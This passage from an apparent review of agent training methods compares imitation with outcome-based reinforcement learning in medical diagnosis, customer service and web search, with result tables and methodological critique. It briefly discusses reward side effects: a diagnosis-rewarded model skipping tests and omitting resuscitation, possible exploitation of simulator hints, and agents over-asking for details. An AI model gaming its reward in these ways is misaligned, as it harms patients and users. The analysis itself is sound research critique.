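In their diagnosis experiment, Qiu and colleagues compared imitation and outcome training on the same models and cases. Each consultation could earn up to 1.6 points: 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.1 for finishing within 12 rounds, and up to 0.5 for the choice of tests, in proportion to its F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of the tests ordered by the model that appear in the patient's reference record) and recall (the share of the reference tests that the model ordered). A separate 72-billion-parameter model judged whether diagnoses and test names matched.

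Training ran for 200 steps, with five simulated consultations per case. If the stated batch size of 512 counts cases, training used about half a million consultations. The table shows results on 750 held-out hospital cases. The figures come from the study's ablation table, and its running text gives slightly different ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: correct diagnoses (%) | Test F1 | Turns | Llama-3.1-8B: correct diagnoses (%) | Test F1 | Turns |
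|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.93 | 10.09 | 1.97 | 25.60 | 18.73 | 4.36 |
| Fine-tuning on all dialogues | 45.33 | 39.70 | 7.98 | 47.07 | 38.63 | 7.89 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 dialogues | 36.13 | 35.35 | 8.36 | 32.00 | 34.37 | 9.03 |
| The same 1,000, then reinforcement learning on the diagnosis | 60.40 | 32.75 | 4.46 | 52.53 | 34.82 | 5.15 |
| The same 1,000, then reinforcement learning on diagnosis and tests | 61.47 | 43.90 | 5.45 | 53.33 | 38.56 | 5.73 |

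With the full reward, Qwen2.5-7B correctly diagnosed about 121 more of the 750 patients than after full fine-tuning, a gain of 16 percentage points, and needed fewer turns. Qwen2.5-14B improved by a similar amount, from 47.60% to 62.67%. Llama gained 6 points, and the 95% confidence intervals of its two scores overlap slightly.

Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the reward for the diagnosis. With that reward alone, Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score for ordering tests fell to 32.75, from 39.70 for the fine-tuned model. Precision was almost unchanged (37.07, compared with 37.51), but recall fell from 50.99 to 33.64. The model ordered fewer tests, so it missed more of those on the reference list, but it named the right disease more often. A reward for the diagnosis gives no credit for ordering a test that doesn't change the diagnosis.

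The reward for test selection brings back some imitation, because it compares the tests the model orders with a list that DeepSeek-v3 selected from those real doctors had ordered. The comparison doesn't depend on wording or sequence. Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 above that of the fine-tuned model. For Llama, it only restored F1 to about the fine-tuned level (38.56, against 38.63 for fine-tuning).

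It is hard to say whether the lower F1 was a fault. Some of the missing tests may have been routine. Others may have been for ruling out a rare but dangerous disease, which a careful doctor would want to do even if the usual diagnosis turns out to be right. Skipping either kind of test has the same effect on the reward for the final diagnosis, except in the few patients who have the rare disease.

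One of the study's examples shows how a model can neglect goals that its reward leaves out. A patient arrives unstable, with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. The trained model orders a pregnancy test and then an ultrasound, and quickly reaches the right diagnosis. But it does not call for resuscitation or alert the surgeons, which physicians had marked as the most important steps. Qiu and colleagues note that they trained the model only to diagnose. Imitating a doctor's full dialogues might have taught the model some of these steps, if the dialogues had included them.

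### How much of the gain comes from the objective

Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already imitated 1,000 dialogues, so the experiment does not compare pure imitation with pure reinforcement learning. After that short stage, reinforcement learning added 25 points to Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, which means most of the final performance did not come from the demonstrations. But the experiment does not show what reinforcement learning would achieve without them. The untrained model ended its consultations after about two turns, which would leave few long work-ups to reinforce. The study also does not include a run that begins with full fine-tuning and continues with reinforcement learning, the natural combination of the two.

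A more serious problem is that the same simulator, DiagGym, supplied the test results during both reinforcement learning and evaluation. The fine-tuned model had been trained only on real test results, while the model trained with reinforcement learning had already been through hundreds of thousands of consultations with DiagGym. Part of the 16-point gain may therefore come from familiarity with how DiagGym writes its results.

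Because DiagGym is given the true diagnosis, its simulated results might also point to the disease more clearly than real ones do, and a model rewarded for correct diagnoses would learn to use such hints. Three physicians reviewed 100 of its simulated cases, and a majority of them found 95 clinically coherent. This suggests that contradictions are rare, but a coherent result can still be too easy to interpret.

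Two other tests help only partly. When the 14-billion-parameter model had to give a diagnosis from real recorded results, it was right 87.87% of the time, about 9 points ahead of the next-best model, so it can read real results. But the test compared it with general and medical models, not with the fine-tuned version of the same model, and therefore does not show how much of the advantage over imitation would remain. The second test used patients from case reports, outpatient notes and a synthetic dataset, and the model's lead over its closest competitor in full consultations shrank from 11.2 points to 3.7. DiagGym supplied the results there too, so the environment was unchanged. Running the fine-tuned and reinforced models in a second, independently built simulator would be a much better test.

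Results from customer-service agents provide some independent support for outcome training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on public demonstrations, then trained them with GRPO on whether the final state of a database was correct. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate across nine domains only from 22.2% to 22.7%, and GRPO raised it to 34.7%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning lowered the rate from 26.6% to 25.4%, and GRPO raised it to 42.5%. Reinforcement learning again started from a fine-tuned model and relied on a simulated user. On the coding tasks of Li, Qiang and colleagues, however, GRPO barely improved on the untrained model.

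### The case for offline training

Reinforcement learning needs an environment that the model can use many thousands of times, and Zhou and colleagues argue that this expense is often unnecessary for research agents. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on live web searches, 50 steps cost about \$350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that two other groups spent more than \$2,900 and \$4,300, respectively, on searches for their main training runs. Large bursts of searches can also hit rate limits, and experiments are hard to repeat because the live web changes from day to day.

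They list the equivalent cost of their offline method as zero, which leaves out the searches needed to collect the data. Their tasks took a research agent 11.2 tool calls on average, so 33,000 demonstrations at that rate would involve about 370,000 calls. At the price they assume, those calls would cost about \$370 if every one were a search, plus the cost of the attempts that the filter rejected. The better argument for offline data is that other researchers can reuse it, whereas each new reinforcement learning run requires paying for searches again.

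The results for OffSeeker, the resulting agent, are good for its size but do not show that online training is dispensable:

| Score (%) | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, fine-tuning only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| OffSeeker 8B, fine-tuning and DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| WebExplorer 8B, with online reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
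| WebSailor-v2 30B, fine-tuning only | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, with online reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that OffSeeker slightly outscores WebSailor-32B, an earlier and larger system, on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard search questions in Chinese. But WebExplorer, which is the same size as OffSeeker, scores higher than it on both BrowseComp tests. The two WebSailor-v2 rows are more informative because they show the same model before and after online training. Online training raised its scores by 7 to 16 points, while DPO raised OffSeeker's by 2 to 4. OffSeeker's 3.9-point gain on GAIA amounts to four more correct answers on the 103 text-only questions.

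Online training does not always help as much. After reinforcement learning, DeepDive, another research agent, scored 15.1% on BrowseComp-ZH, down from 15.7%, and 6.3% on BrowseComp, up from 5.6%. These systems differ in their data and base models, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of choosing offline or online training. The right experiment would start both methods from the same fine-tuned model and allow them the same number of searches.

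OffSeeker's DPO stage also goes beyond pure imitation, because it uses scores for the model's own attempts. It therefore also needs a way to judge the results. This is easy for a question with a known answer or code with unit tests. It is much harder for a conversation about a bereavement or a career, where people would disagree about the same advice and its effects may take years to appear. Next-response training can use recorded replies to such conversations without scoring them.

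### Credit for individual turns

Several methods try to divide the final score among the turns. The most direct is to restart the interaction after each action and see how often it still succeeds. Wang and colleagues define a step's reward as the average outcome when the model continues from there, and estimate it from five continuations. They treat an action as a mistake if its estimate is lower than that of the demonstrator's previous action.

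Five continuations give a rough estimate. If both actions leave a 60% chance of success, the second will look worse 37% of the time by chance alone. The method also needs many additional runs, 60 for an interaction of 12 steps. The program must also be able to return the environment to each step.

Zhao and colleagues get information about individual turns from the user's next message, which is already part of the interaction. A user who supplies a requested booking number has probably understood the question, and one who objects to a proposal has probably found something wrong with it. Their method, FACA, divides an interaction into segments, each containing everything the agent does between two user messages. Along with every message, the simulated user writes a label that the agent never sees. The label is +1 if the user confirms, closes the conversation or gives a requested detail, −1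 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes the goal, and 0 if the message is vague.

For segment $q$ of run $k$, let $f_{k,q}$ be the label of the user message that follows. FACA compares it with the labels at the same point in other runs of the task and adds the result to the ordinary advantage:

$$
A_{k,q} = A_k + \lambda\,\frac{f_{k,q} - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.
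$$

Suppose two of four runs succeed, so that each success has an outcome advantage of 1. In one of the successful runs, the user objects after the second segment, while the users in the other three runs respond well there. The second term for that segment is −0.87, so its total weight is 0.13. The segments where the agent repaired the mistake keep their full credit or get more. The labels can also differ within a group whose runs all failed, which provides a training signal where GRPO alone would provide none.

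Averaged over three training runs, FACA raised the success rate across nine customer-service domains from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one. The comparison runs used the same simulated user, starting model and settings, but only the outcome reward. Single runs of the smaller model tested whether the content and timing of the labels matter:

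| Use of the labels | Average of nine domains (%) | Telecom (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 34.70 | 30.26 |
| Applied to the segment just before the message | 39.37 | 47.37 |
| Shifted by one segment | 33.92 | 29.39 |
| Replaced by random labels | 32.66 | 26.32 |
| Applied with the opposite sign | 15.08 | 17.11 |

Random or displaced labels gave no benefit, so the gain does not come merely from varying the weights within a run.

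Most of the improvement comes from telecom support, which was not among the training domains. In the larger model, the two telecom tests account for 97% of the gain, and the other seven tests improved by an average of only 0.4 points. Telecom users carry out steps on their own phones, so they often say in their next message whether the agent's instruction worked. An airline customer cannot see whether the agent changed the right database entry. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method depends on how much the user can observe, not on the length of the conversation.

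The labels come from a simulator that outputs its intentions. Real users don't state theirs, so a developer would have to infer their reactions from the text. Some labels also penalize the agent unfairly, since a customer may change their mind for reasons unrelated to what it said. Because every requested detail counts as progress, the reward could encourage an agent to ask for more details than it needs. The cap on $\lambda$ and the outcome reward limit this risk.

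Ye and colleagues' method, DeltaTTG, works without a user. They train a separate model on recorded runs to predict, at each step, whether the agent will succeed and how many tokens it still has to write. An action that lowers the token estimate from 900 to 400 counts as 500 tokens of progress. In a successful run, the actions with the most progress get most of the credit, and in a failed run, the actions that increased the remaining work get most of the blame. The method only redistributes the advantage within a run and never changes its sign, so a useful action in a failed run can still become less likely, though by less than it would without the redistribution.

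DeltaTTG, which assigns credit by turn, scored an average of 5.7 points higher than GRPO with Qwen3-4B and 7.2 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B across tests of household tasks, scientific search and tool use. GRPO can also be improved without turn-level credit. With Qwen3-4B, DAPO, a variant that still gives every turn in a run the same credit, came within 2.5 points of DeltaTTG and beat two other methods that assign credit by turn. With Llama, both of those methods beat DAPO.
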